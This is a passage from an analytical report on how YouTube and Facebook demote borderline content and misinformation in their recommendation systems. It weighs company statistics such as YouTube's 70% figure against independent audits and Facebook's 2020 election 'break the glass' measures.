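n/(n + 1) × (unwanted share in those data) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The last term is a safety margin for limited data. With 999 cases and a ceiling of 2%, the unwanted share in the data has to be about 1.9% or lower. If future users resemble past ones, the average unwanted share in new lists will then stay under the ceiling.

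To avoid short lists, the researchers filled gaps with videos the person had already watched without flagging. On Kuaishou data, with lists of 20, this preserved more of the ranking's quality than removal alone. The guarantee failed when the system could reuse any unflagged video, because people sometimes flag a video only on its second appearance. The guarantee held when the system could reuse only videos the person had at least partly watched the first time. At a ceiling of zero, the system had to remove or replace everything.

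An average can also hide how unevenly exposure is distributed. If 1,000 people each watch 100 videos, a 2% ceiling allows 2,000 unwanted viewings. That could mean two per person, or 100 each for 20 people. A ranker designed to lose as little engagement as possible will tend towards the second, because those 20 are the keenest viewers. One remedy is to apply the limit to the people with the most exposure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Singh and others on a change to YouTube's recommender that was meant to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

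### What a rule covers

A rule may apply in only some of the places where people find videos. YouTube wrote in 2019 that its borderline rule would affect only recommendations, and that the videos could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. It expected the rule to cover less than 1% of the videos on the site, and at first only a very small set in the United States. The boost for authoritative videos is instead limited by topic, to news and information.

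Suppose a borderline video gets 60 of its 100 daily views from recommendations to people who don't subscribe, and 40 from subscriptions, search and outside links. A demotion that cuts those recommended views by 70% leaves 18 of them, so the total falls by 42%, to 58. The total falls by less if some people who no longer get the recommendation search for the video. In this example, 69% of the remaining views come from places the rule doesn't cover. YouTube reported in 2021 that borderline videos got most of their views from such places. A successful demotion would produce that result, but it also means that the rule didn't cover most of the remaining viewing.

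One argument for these limits is that hiding a video from someone who subscribed to the channel or searched for the video by name interferes more with their choices than leaving it out of a stranger's feed. However, the limits also mean that the rule has the least effect on a channel's most devoted viewers, who may be the ones most influenced by what the channel tells them.

Meta says it also lets people adjust how strongly Facebook demotes problematic or low-quality content in their own feeds, through a control called Reduce. Someone who turns it down is in effect choosing a multiplier closer to 1. This addresses much of the complaint that a platform decides what its users should see, but it also means Facebook can no longer use that part of the rule to overrule a person who wants misinformation.

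### What demoted videos teach the ranker

A demoted video still accumulates watch time from subscribers, from people who find it through search, and from some who get it as a recommendation despite the penalty. Unless engineers remove this watch time from the log, it helps train the model that predicts engagement in the same way as watch time on any other video.

The demotion also changes who is watching. Suppose 1,000 people used to get A as a recommendation and watched for two minutes on average, while 100 subscribers watched for ten. The overall average was 2.7 minutes. If the demotion removes 900 of the recommended viewings, the average rises to 6 minutes, although nobody likes the video any more than before. A model without data on how viewers arrived would rate A as more than twice as engaging as before. A's score could then climb from 0.90 towards 1.50 and cancel the halving. A good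 ranker takes subscriptions into account, so the real effect should be smaller.

Position has the opposite effect. The Reddit experiment showed that people choose the same post less often when it is further down. A model that ignored this would underestimate A's appeal and demote it further. The same would happen to a video that the classifier had flagged by mistake, and its ranking might not fully recover even after the platform removed the label.

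Watching A also affects the rest of the feed. In a system like YouTube's 2016 one, watch history shapes the shortlist, so someone who opens A from a friend's link will get more candidates like it. Any that the classifier has missed keep their full scores.

Engineers could leave flagged videos out of the training data, out of each viewer's history, or both. The model would then have less data on such videos and make worse predictions for wrongly flagged ones. YouTube didn't say in its 2019 or 2021 posts whether it does either. Adding negative feedback to the training data doesn't always help. In tests by De Toni and colleagues, two models trained on flags as well as viewing had to replace more videos to stay under the same ceiling than two trained without flags, probably because flags were so rare.

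### Whether content near the line is more engaging

The right size for a demotion depends on how much extra engagement flagged content attracts. Facebook and YouTube have given opposite answers.

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a November 2018 note that engagement rises as content gets close to the limit of what Facebook allows, wherever the company draws that limit. The pattern held for almost every category, including revealing photos that stopped short of nudity and offensive posts that fell outside the definition of hate speech. He concluded that stricter rules on what to remove would not solve the problem, because people would move to content just inside the new limit. VWS (2020), a file from the Dutch health ministry, contains the full text of the note.

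His remedy was to reduce the distribution of content as it approaches the line. On a press call the same day (transcript in Facebook, 2018), he said the company was doing this "across all our systems", including the groups and pages it recommends.

A single multiplier may not remove the incentive to post content close to the policy line. Suppose three posts, each closer to the line than the one before, have engagement scores of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.8. If the platform flags the last two and multiplies both scores by 0.7, they fall to 0.84 and 1.26, so the post nearest the line still gets the widest distribution. Multipliers of 0.8 and 0.5 would give 0.96 and 0.90, so distribution would fall as posts get closer to the line. To remove the incentive, the penalty has to grow faster than engagement does, which requires a label with more than one level.

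YouTube said in 2021 that it had seen no evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average. It cited the low view counts of flat-earth videos and surveys in which only a very small share of viewers found borderline content satisfying.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. Zuckerberg was writing about engagement, which on Facebook includes comments and shares, and he said that people often dislike the posts in question. Low survey scores on YouTube are consistent with that. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports similar evidence from a Stanford-led study of X, which found that the feed wrongly treats outrage as interest. Zuckerberg's category was also broader than YouTube's. By 2019 YouTube already had separate rules against recommending racy, violent and tabloid-style videos, so some of the most eye-catching material may never have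 counted as borderline there.

Average watch time can also hide a small, devoted audience. Suppose that 2 in 100 people watch a flat-earth video for 20 minutes and the other 98 leave after ten seconds. The average is about 34 seconds, well below that of a video everyone watches for a minute. A personalised ranker would still put the flat-earth video first for the 2 who watched it for 20 minutes.

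Neither company has published the data behind its claim, and even if they did, figures from a feed that already demotes some content would be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably work out how quality and engagement are related from only what a ranked feed has shown. For example, a collection of 400 videos might be half engaging and half good, with no connection between the two, giving 100 of each combination. The ranker shows any video that is engaging, good or both. Of the 300 it shows, all 100 bad ones are engaging, but only half of the 200 good ones are. An analyst who saw only those 300 would conclude that bad videos are more engaging, although in the full collection they are not.

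Total views can mislead in the other direction. YouTube made its flat-earth comparison two years after it began demoting those videos, so they were already appearing in fewer feeds. Zuckerberg's figures on revealing photos are more useful because, he wrote, they came from before Facebook changed how it distributed such photos. However, the feed was already choosing posts by predicted engagement.

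In a 2020 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, switching people to a chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the ranked feeds also used quality scores, which may account for the whole difference, so the experiment doesn't settle whether engagement ranking itself favours reliable sources.

The platform could get better data by filling a small share of feed slots at random, ignoring both predicted engagement and labels. It could then compare watch time, shares and survey answers per showing at different distances from the line, separately for each topic and for viewers with different histories. A fair objection is that the platform would knowingly recommend some borderline videos, but its rules already allow those videos to stay up, and a random draw would contain few of them. If 0.5% of videos were borderline,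 a million random showings would include about 5,000 of them, enough for a reasonable estimate of the average.

Without such an experiment, the evidence tends to support Zuckerberg's claim, at least for Facebook. A 2019 internal analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were much more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. The conflicts that workshop participants reported between quality and engagement, including sharing, also fit his claim. Watch time on YouTube could well be different, because a viewer can share an outrageous video after a few seconds but has to keep watching to add minutes.

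## What YouTube's rules changed

In December 2019, eleven months after announcing that it would demote borderline videos, YouTube reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching them through recommendations. The company has repeated this figure for years. Independent researchers' results range from a large fall in recommended conspiracy videos to almost no improvement. The results often differ because the researchers measured different things.

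### The 70% fall

According to a footnote in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (2019), YouTube made the calculation by comparing average watch time over the 28 days to 14 October 2019 with watch time in January 2019, when it had first acted. The comparison covers only American viewing that came from recommendations to non-subscribers.

By October, YouTube had made more than 30 changes to reduce such recommendations, so the figure describes their combined effect. It may also reflect deleted videos. YouTube tightened its hate speech rules in June 2019, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group quoted in Google's 2025 risk assessment, found a "dramatic drop" in Holocaust denial on the site around that spring. Deleting a Holocaust-denial video that had counted as borderline in January would lower the autumn figure even if YouTube had demoted nothing.

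Interest in a conspiracy theory can also fade by itself. To separate that from the effect of the rules, YouTube would have to compare viewers under the new ranking with a holdout group that kept the old one, and the post reports no such comparison.

YouTube doesn't say how it identified borderline videos for this calculation either. If it used its own classifier, the January and October totals both leave out the videos it missed. Suppose Americans spent 100,000 hours a day on borderline videos from these recommendations in January, and the classifier recognised the videos behind 80,000 of those hours. Demotion cuts those 80,000 hours by 70%, to 24,000. Unrecognised borderline videos take some of their places, and rise from 20,000 hours to 30,000. YouTube would report a fall of 70%, but the actual total would have fallen by 46%, to 54,000 hours.

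The figure doesn't cover other countries. YouTube extended its changes first to the rest of the English-speaking world, then to every market by March 2021. It wrote that people elsewhere were also watching less borderline content from recommendations, but gave no numbers.

Data on where borderline videos get their views offers some indirect support for the claim. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) cites a 2018 company statement that recommendations drive 70% of all viewing (an unrelated 70%). By 2021, however, recommendations to non-subscribers supplied less than half the views of borderline videos. This is weak evidence because the 2018 figure includes recommendations to subscribers and the 2021 statement doesn't.

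### Below 1% of what?

In 2021, YouTube wrote that consumption of borderline content from its recommendations was "significantly below 1%", but didn't say what the percentage was of. Tubefilter (2022) took a similar statement by Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, to mean that fewer than 1% of the views on borderline videos come from recommendations. YouTube more likely meant a percentage of everything people watch, because the 2021 post also set a goal as a share of overall views.

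These readings differ greatly. If 8,000 of a million views are on borderline videos, and 3,000 of those come from recommendations, then recommended borderline views are 0.3% of all views but 37.5% of borderline views. Tubefilter's version would be true only if fewer than 80 of the 8,000 came from recommendations.

The goal of staying under 0.5% also exists in two versions. The post counts all views of borderline videos that come from recommendations, while the company's leaflet counts only recommendations to non-subscribers and doesn't state what total the 0.5% is measured against. The leaflet's version looks easy to meet, because YouTube says that borderline content is "a fraction of 1%" of what people watch. Even if that fraction were 0.9%, and a little under half of it came from recommendations to non-subscribers, those recommendations would account for less than 0.45% of viewing. So the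 company may have set a goal it had already reached. The post's version is harder to meet because it includes recommendations to subscribers.

The share of views that go to recommended borderline videos can also fall because total views grow. If recommendations produce 4 million borderline views a day while total views rise from 1 billion to 1.5 billion, the share drops from 0.4% to 0.27%, even though people see as many borderline videos as before. This matters more now that YouTube has a feed of short clips that people swipe through, since someone can watch dozens of them in the time one long video takes. Measuring hours watched instead of views would avoid most of the problem.

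### What the European filings add

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, Google has to assess YouTube's risks every year and pay for an outside audit. The YouTube chapter of the 2025 assessment gives a violative view rate of about 0.1%, which covers rule-breaking videos, but no figure for borderline viewing. Google (2024) reported the same rate.

That rate can improve when YouTube loosens its rules. Once the company allowed some public-interest videos to break a rule for up to half their length, videos that would have counted as violations became acceptable. The rate would go down even if people kept watching them.

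YouTube's method for measuring views of rule-breaking videos would also work for borderline ones. Reviewers judge which videos in a sample break the rules, so the result doesn't depend on what the classifier caught. The evaluators who already rate borderline content could judge a similar sample, and YouTube could report separately how much of the viewing came from the home page, "up next", subscriptions and search.

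Google itself rates the risk that remains after its measures as elevated for misleading information, civic discourse, harassment and public health. For content that promotes practices harmful to health, it rates its preparedness as "effective" but not "optimal", partly because such content spreads quickly.

Google changed the wording of the promotion rule between the two assessments. In 2024, it wrote that recommendations on news, politics and medicine took the channel's authoritativeness into account. The 2025 edition refers to accuracy and quality, and to "high-quality" sources. The ranking may not have changed with the wording, but outsiders can't tell without exposure figures.

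For teenagers, YouTube also limits repeated recommendations of videos that may be harmless on their own, such as those that idealise a body type. In March 2025 it added more topics, including bad financial advice and videos that show teenagers being cruel. Again, the chapter doesn't report how many fewer of these videos teenagers now see, the kind of gap that Chapman and Steinberg criticise.

The audits have done little to fill this gap. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), which uses the audits of YouTube and Facebook as its main examples, criticises auditors for limited testing and a "surprising reluctance" to test recommender systems and form an opinion on them. In its reply to the next round of audits, Google (2025) lists the auditors' recommendations on recommender transparency, risk assessment and risk mitigation for its services as a group.

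### Before and after January 2019

The best independent evidence of a fall comes from *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020), by Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid, who were already collecting data when YouTube announced the change. They gathered more than eight million "up next" recommendations between October 2018 and February 2020, without logging in, starting from videos by over a thousand popular news and information channels. They then used a classifier to identify which of the recommended videos were conspiracy videos.

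By early 2020, conspiracy videos were about 40% less common in these recommendations than when YouTube announced its measures. The drop had been larger in the spring of 2019. YouTube had almost stopped recommending videos that said the Earth was flat or that the American government had carried out the 9/11 attacks, but it still recommended ones that said aliens built the pyramids or climate change was a hoax.

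The 40% and 70% figures could both be right, because Faddoul and colleagues counted recommendations while YouTube measured watch time. If demotion removes 40% of the recommendations and moves the rest to places where people click half as often, watch time falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of its old level, a drop of 70%. The periods and the definitions of a bad video also differ, so this example shows only that the figures are compatible.

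The researchers never logged in, so their results cover only viewers without a watch history and can't show what happened to someone who had been watching conspiracy videos for months.

Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2021), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing across Online Social Platforms*, looked at a different consequence. YouTube left the demoted videos online, so people could still post links to them elsewhere. The researchers tracked links on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around the announcement, using an interrupted time series. In its basic form this is

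links = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D

where t is the date, T is the date of the announcement, and D is 0 before it and 1 after. The value of c is any sudden jump at the announcement, and d is the change in the trend. For example, if links to a group of videos had been growing by 10 a week and d is −15, they now fall by 5 a week.

Sharing of conspiracy videos that YouTube had demonstrably recommended less began to trend downwards on both Twitter and Reddit. Links to mainstream news increased, so a general decline in sharing YouTube videos is an unlikely explanation. But across all videos from conspiracy channels, the researchers found no significant change in sharing on Twitter and a jump on Reddit. Perhaps the channels' owners or fans were making up for lost recommendations.

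The encouraging half of this result has a problem. A video past its peak loses recommendations and links at the same time, whatever YouTube does, so choosing videos because their recommendations had fallen would tend to select ones that people were about to stop sharing anyway. The comparison with news doesn't fully remove this problem, because news channels keep producing new videos.

Buntain and colleagues also describe a deeper objection from Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips, who argue that far-right videos grew on YouTube because people wanted them and traditional media didn't supply them. If so, changing recommendations would make little difference to the wider problem. The downward trend is some evidence against the strongest version of this view, since demand alone wouldn't explain a turn in January 2019. But the jump on Reddit fits their view rather well.

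### Accounts that watch conspiracy videos

A sock-puppet audit can study how YouTube treats viewers with a watch history by building one for automated accounts. For *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2021), Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues did this in March 2021, ten times for each of five topics. Each account watched 40 videos that promoted a conspiracy theory, for up to half an hour each, and then 40 that debunked it. The researchers recorded YouTube's recommendations along the way and labelled 2,914 videos by hand.

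They gave each video a score of 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked it, and 0 if it did neither, and averaged the scores. They then compared the recommendations at the end of the conspiracy phase with those from an audit that Hussein and colleagues had run in mid-2019:

| Topic | Mid-2019 | March 2021 | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.14 | 0.26 | None |
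| Chemtrails | 0.05 | 0.03 | None |
| Flat Earth | −0.16 | −0.15 | None |
| Moon landing | −0.08 | −0.32 | Better |
| Vaccines | −0.28 | 0.00 | Worse |

Across all topics, the average went from −0.07 to −0.04, also not a significant change. The team had expected an improvement because of YouTube's promises, but wrote that "sadly" they had not found much.

This comparison fairly measures progress between 2019 and 2021, but it is a poor test of the borderline rule because the rule had already been running for about half a year by mid-2019. YouTube said that June that the rule had already cut views of borderline videos from recommendations by more than half. If most of the effect came early, an audit that started afterward would find little change. The 2021 accounts had also watched 40 conspiracy videos by the time of the comparison, instead of 20, which could have made their recommendations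 look worse.

Averaging also mixes the effects of demotion and promotion. On vaccines, videos that promoted misinformation rose from 1% to 8% of recommendations, while those that debunked it fell from 29% to 9%. About three-quarters of the decline in the score therefore came from the drop in debunking videos. Many of the videos that replaced them were neutral, and the researchers think COVID-19 was partly responsible. Outside events affected other topics too. For example, Lana Del Rey released a song with "Chemtrails" in the title, which appeared in the results.

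The change within the 2021 experiment is more worrying for YouTube. At the start, 14% of the recommendations beside the 9/11 videos promoted misinformation. The share was 43% after accounts watched 40 conspiracy videos, and back to 13% after they watched 40 debunking videos. On vaccines, it rose from 2% to 13%. It did not rise significantly on the other three topics. So on at least one topic that YouTube had named when it announced the rule, an account's viewing still had a large effect on how much misinformation it was offered, which demotion by a fixed multiplier would allow.

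Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, extended this work by training a model to label the thousands of videos that the team hadn't watched. They again found no significant overall improvement. Debunking videos became much more common on the home page and beside the video being played as soon as an account had watched one. The recommendations evidently depended heavily on what the account had just watched. The model was right 82% of the time, so its labels are better for tracking a large change like this than for measuring small changes in a rare kind of video.

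Other audits found less misinformation. In a 2023 study from the University of Illinois and the UN's Global Pulse initiative, Ng and colleagues asked people to start from a World Health Organization video about COVID-19 and reach an anti-vaccine video in as few clicks as possible. They also collected recommendations from browsers without a history. Across more than 27,000 recommendations, the share of anti-vaccine or vaccine-hesitant videos stayed below 6% at every step, which is low given that people were trying to find such videos. But YouTube was deleting false claims about COVID-19 vaccines at the time, so demotion alone doesn't explain the result.

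Haroon and colleagues (2023) tested YouTube's recommendations with 100,000 automated accounts whose political leanings ranged from very left to very right. YouTube mostly recommended videos that agreed with each account's politics. As the accounts followed the recommendations, the videos did not become meaningfully more extreme, but more of them came from channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as those about conspiracies or QAnon. Videos from these channels made up at most 2.5% of recommendations, but 36% of the accounts received at least one.

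Those two figures are consistent. If each recommendation has a 1% chance of being problematic, the chance of at least one in 45 is 1 − 0.99⁴⁵, or about 36%. YouTube can therefore truthfully call such recommendations rare even when a critic correctly reports that over a third of accounts got one.

### What people watched

Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the behavior of people rather than automated accounts, which only click as instructed. They recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and combined it with survey answers. Nearly all the viewing of extremist channels came from a small group, most of whom had already expressed strong racial or gender resentment. About 0.6% of participants accounted for about 80% of the time spent on these channels.

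Many of these viewers subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw a recommendation for such a channel, and rarely clicked on one when they did. Chen and colleagues suggest that YouTube's 2019 changes may be the reason, but the study can't test this because it has no data from before 2019. Also, 0.6% of the sample is only about seven people.

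An earlier study makes the explanation less certain. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) used a panel of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no evidence that recommendations were systematically causing people to watch far-right videos. What people watched on YouTube resembled what they read and watched elsewhere on the web. YouTube cited research of this kind in its 2021 post. The finding supports the company's defence of its recommender, but it weakens the case that the 2019 rule achieved much for these viewers, because the rule can't have stopped recommendations from leading people to extremist channels if they weren't doing so before.

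Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) then combined people's real viewing histories from 2021 and 2022 with automated accounts. Several bots watched the same opening stretch of a person's history. One bot continued with the videos the person chose. The others, called counterfactual bots, followed fixed rules, such as always taking the top "up next" video or picking at random from the home page.

On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the person did. The difference was largest for people who watched the most partisan videos. In a second test, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. The suggestions beside the video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while the home page changed more slowly.

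This is the strongest evidence that recent recommendations pull heavy partisan viewers towards the middle, because it compares the recommender's suggestions with what the same people chose to watch. It doesn't show what those people would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything, since recommendations had already helped shape the viewing histories that the bots copied. Partisan videos are also different from borderline ones, since a very partisan video can be calm and accurate, and a video about a miracle cure may not be partisan at all.

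### Shorts and the latest audits

Researchers have begun to audit YouTube Shorts, the feed of short videos that users swipe through. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) follows chains of recommendations that start from videos about the South China Sea or Taiwan's election. The recommendations became much less relevant to the topic after the first step and moved towards entertainment. When the test accounts watched each video for longer, the drift lasted longer.

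Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, used key frames from each video instead of titles and tags, which can be misleading. They had a model caption the frames, then compared frames and captions along the chain of recommendations. They too found that recommendations drifted away from the starting topic, and that the results differed between political and general topics.

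Either a harm rule or simple engagement ranking could explain why the feed drops politics at once. A feed that does this will show little political misinformation, but it will also show little reliable political reporting. Engagement ranking would have much the same result if most people prefer comedy to videos about the South China Sea. The researchers measured topic, category and tone, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

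Chouaki and colleagues tested whether reading misinformation on other websites affects YouTube's home page. Google's tracking software runs on many news sites, and the company says it may use such data for recommendations. The researchers used automated, logged-out browsers to watch one sports video, visit news articles, and then return to YouTube over five days. They compared the text of recommended videos with claims fact-checkers had rated false.

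In Chrome with its normal settings, the recommendations became slightly more similar to the false claims, by 0.0134 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but in Brave, a browser that blocks tracking, they did not. This preliminary result, from 100 automated accounts, suggests that what people read on other websites slightly affects YouTube's recommendations. It doesn't show that YouTube recommended more misinformation, because a video debunking a claim uses many of the same words as one promoting it.

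### Why the results differ

Each of these studies compares YouTube's recommendations with something else, and the choice of comparison largely determines what it can show:

| Research | Whose viewing | Where on YouTube | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faddoul and colleagues | Logged-out browser | "Up next" | The months before the rule |
| Buntain and colleagues | People posting on Twitter and Reddit | Links on other sites | The months before the rule |
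| Tomlein and colleagues | Accounts with a conspiracy history | Beside the video, search | An audit from mid-2019 |
| Haroon and colleagues | Accounts with a political history | Home page, "up next" | Earlier steps and other leanings |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,181 Americans | All viewing | Subscribers with non-subscribers |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) | Copies of real histories | Home page, beside the video | What the same people chose |

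Only the studies in the first two rows of the table have data from just before and just after the rule, and both found a decline, at least for videos that YouTube had clearly targeted. The later studies looked at the recommender only after the rule was in place. Tomlein and colleagues found that YouTube still recommends many 9/11 conspiracy videos, but this doesn't show that the rule failed, because nobody ran the same accounts in 2018. For the same reason, the low exposure that Chen and colleagues measured in 2020 doesn't show that the rule succeeded.

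A bot account that watches 40 conspiracy videos in a row shows what YouTube would recommend to such a viewer, but not how many such viewers exist. A panel of real users shows what is common, but may include too few heavy viewers to reveal much about them. The panels are therefore more informative about whether the rule protects the average user, while the bots are more informative about people who are already deep in a conspiracy theory.

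An audit's results also depend on which part of the site it records. Sidebar suggestions depend strongly on the video that is playing, so an audit that records them during a conspiracy video will find more conspiracy videos. The home page reflects a longer viewing history and changes more slowly. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit run from Kyrgyzstan with Kyrgyz as the preferred language, records the home page, search results, autoplay and the sidebar separately. More audits should do this, since YouTube could improve one of these and leave another mostly unchanged.

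Results differ between topics for several reasons. A classifier can easily recognise an old theory about the Moon landing because evaluators have seen many examples, and YouTube can recommend plenty of debunking videos instead. New subjects have few examples and few replacement videos. Researchers also label videos differently. Members of Tomlein's team agreed less closely with the 2019 auditors than with one another, even on the same vaccine and conspiracy videos.

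Demotion probably did reduce recommendations of well-known conspiracy theories to people who weren't looking for them. The independent estimate of a 40% drop in one set of recommendations is more trustworthy than YouTube's figure of 70%, though it covers only viewers without a watch history. There is much weaker evidence that demotion protected people who had already been watching such videos, and in the bot tests it often didn't for 9/11 conspiracy videos. YouTube never claimed that demotion would protect subscribers to a channel.

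### Whether authoritative sources gained

In 2017, YouTube started to prioritise authoritative sources in search results and in the panel beside a video. In its 2019 post, it reported that for news events such as Brexit, 93% of the videos in the top ten search results worldwide came from "high-authority" channels, and that consumption of authoritative news partners' channels had grown by 60% that year.

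The 93% figure covers search. Someone who types "Brexit" has already asked for news, whereas a recommendation has to compete with everything else the person might watch. YouTube also decides which sources count as authoritative. If it sorts results by its own authority score, a large share of the top ten will have high scores whether or not the sources are reliable. The company also did not publish the share from before 2017.

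The 60% growth in viewing of authoritative news is hard to interpret without knowing how much other viewing grew. If other viewing, such as partisan commentary, also grew by 60%, authoritative news would have the same share as before. Elections, new partners and a larger audience could all have contributed to the growth. A holdout group of users who didn't get the boost would separate its effect from these influences, as a holdout would for demotion.

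The risk assessments also rely on search. Google's example in both 2024 and 2025 is a French user who searches for how to stop smoking and gets videos from hospitals, cancer centres and the national health authority. The result is useful, but it is for a single query, and most people who see a doubtful video in their feed never searched for it.

Independent tests of promotion are scarce and hard to interpret. In the vaccine results from Tomlein and colleagues, the share of debunking videos in the top "up next" position fell from 77% to 19% between 2019 and 2021. Neutral videos mostly replaced them, and these may well have included news reports from sources that YouTube considers authoritative. The researchers labelled what each video said about the conspiracy theory, not who had made it, so promoting authoritative sources could have worked as YouTube intended and still produced a worse score.

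Ibrahim and others, cited by Chouaki and colleagues, found that YouTube's American recommendations lean left even for accounts without a history, and tend to draw users away from extreme content. A boost for established news outlets might produce that pattern if those outlets lean left of the average political channel, but other features of the ranking might also produce it. People who disagree about which outlets are reliable would also interpret the finding differently.

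*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) uses a better design for this question. During the French presidential campaign, from 17 January to 10 April 2022, automated browsers ran 180 sessions a day. Each opened a video from YouTube's national news section and then let autoplay choose four more. The researchers labelled every video by type of source and political orientation. YouTube deliberately features news in that section, so the later videos show whether the ordinary recommender kept showing established outlets. The title suggests that it often didn't. But the browsers had no history, so a real viewer of French news might get quite different videos.

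YouTube wrote in 2019 that it was exploring ways to let external researchers study its systems. If it gave them data on a random group of users for whom the authority boost was turned off, they could compare what users with and without the boost were offered, what they chose, and whether the boosted videos held viewers' attention or were skipped.

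## What Facebook's demotions and emergency measures changed

Facebook added dozens of temporary ranking and moderation rules around the 2020 American presidential election and withdrew many of them within weeks. Researchers can therefore look for changes both when rules were added and when they were withdrawn, which YouTube's gradual tightening doesn't allow. A software fault later disabled part of Facebook's ordinary demotion system for months, and in 2025 its parent company, Meta, dropped some of the rules in the United States.

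### Sixty-three emergency measures

Facebook employees who worked on elections prepared 63 measures that they called "break the glass", according to a draft staff memo from the January 6th Select Committee (2023), the congressional panel that investigated the attack on the US Capitol. The team wanted to slow the spread of potentially harmful posts, which often meant somewhat less growth, and had to persuade sceptical executives, including Mark Zuckerberg. Facebook introduced one set of measures before the vote on 3 November. Violent and inciting posts then rose by as much as 45% on some counts, and the company added more measures.

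One of the additions demoted news publishers with a low "news ecosystem quality" score, Facebook's own rating of news sources. Up to 70% of posts from Facebook pages that tried to delegitimise the election came from publishers with low scores, so Facebook could demote much of this material without judging each claim about ballots.

The full list of measures has never become public. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes the twelve in the memo, which he helped write. Some used "proportional demotion", which cut a post's distribution by a percentage equal to the classifier's confidence that it broke the rules. For example, a post rated 80% likely to be incitement lost 80% of its distribution.

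Proportional demotion avoids a sharp cutoff, but Facebook had to act on low-confidence predictions to reach most of the harmful posts. If the classifier's percentages were accurate, 70 of every 100 posts rated 30% likely to be incitement were not incitement, and each lost almost a third of its distribution. Executives at first resisted acting on such predictions but gradually accepted it.

By early December, Facebook's measures of incitement were back at pre-election levels. The company set 8 December as its target for ending the emergency rules, and withdrew at least 34 of the 63 after that date. Jackson's account gives the history of several:

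| Measure | Withdrawn | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional demotion of likely hate speech and incitement | Early December | Reinstated after 6 January |
| Demotion of posts with keywords about voter fraud | 30 November | Reinstated after 6 January, ended late that month |
| Demotion of users who repeatedly posted false claims | December | Reinstated temporarily in January |
| Demotion of videos from low-quality publishers | Kept | Still in place when Meta gave the committee its list |
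| Exclusion of groups less than 21 days old from recommendations | Kept | No public sign that Facebook ended it |

Facebook managers approved several more measures on 6 January, after rioters had entered the Capitol, according to Fortune (2021). Fortune also quotes an internal analysis of the "Stop the Steal" groups, which promoted the claim that Democrats had stolen the election. The analysis concluded that an early focus on individual violations "made us miss the harm in the broader network". As with diet videos, a classifier that scores one post at a time can miss harm that builds up across many posts.

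Accounts differ on why Facebook withdrew so many of the measures. The committee's staff blamed fear of angering Republican politicians more than the pursuit of engagement. Jackson reports that Facebook dropped some changes to groups after an internal study found that they slowed group growth too much for the harm they prevented. Both explanations could be true of different measures, and either would show that Facebook's managers treated the overrides as something to use sparingly.

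### Misinformation as the rules came and went

The most detailed record of the period is *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), by researchers who worked with Meta. It covers about a billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and the end of January 2021. For posts with at least 100 reshares, the researchers could trace the chain of sharing and count the views. They classed a post as misinformation if Facebook's outside fact-checkers had rated it false, or if software had matched it to something the fact-checkers had rated.

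Daily views of these widely shared false posts fell from about 50 million in July to nearly zero just before the election. They jumped the day after the vote, then declined again during November. In December, as Facebook withdrew the emergency measures, the number of large misinformation cascades rose about tenfold.

The autumn decline is weaker evidence than it looks that the emergency measures had an effect. It had been under way since July, and the researchers date the period of intense intervention from 9 October. They think Facebook was already tightening its general moderation. The rise in December is stronger evidence, because interest in politics would normally fade after an election. But the Stop the Steal movement was growing at the time, so people may also have been posting more false claims. The researchers call their analysis descriptive, and the academics among them asked Meta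 for more details of the measures but did not get them.

They also found that under its ordinary rules, Facebook reduced the reach of any page with two strikes from fact-checkers in 90 days, and of any group with three, but had no equivalent penalty for individual users. False posts mostly spread through long chains of users resharing to their friends, and about 1% of users accounted for most of this resharing. The researchers think the penalties on pages and groups are the simplest explanation for that pattern. In May 2021, Facebook extended the penalty to individual users.

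In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect from a different dataset, which Meta had released to outside researchers and which records how often people viewed links on Facebook. They took news links shared at least 100 times, from more than a thousand sources, and classed a source as untrustworthy if the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated its factual reporting as mixed or worse. They then compared weekly views over the year around the election.

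From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was around 24% lower than in the surrounding months. NewsGuard's ratings gave similar results. University College Dublin's *New eLetter in Science questions Meta-funded study* (2024) described this as a cut in "views of misinformation by at least 24%". That is a different claim, because the share would also fall if people viewed more news from reliable sources. Bagchi and colleagues do report that average views per low-quality article fell, but they give no percentage. They add that a surge of false election claims may have hidden part of the effect, which gives some support to "at least".

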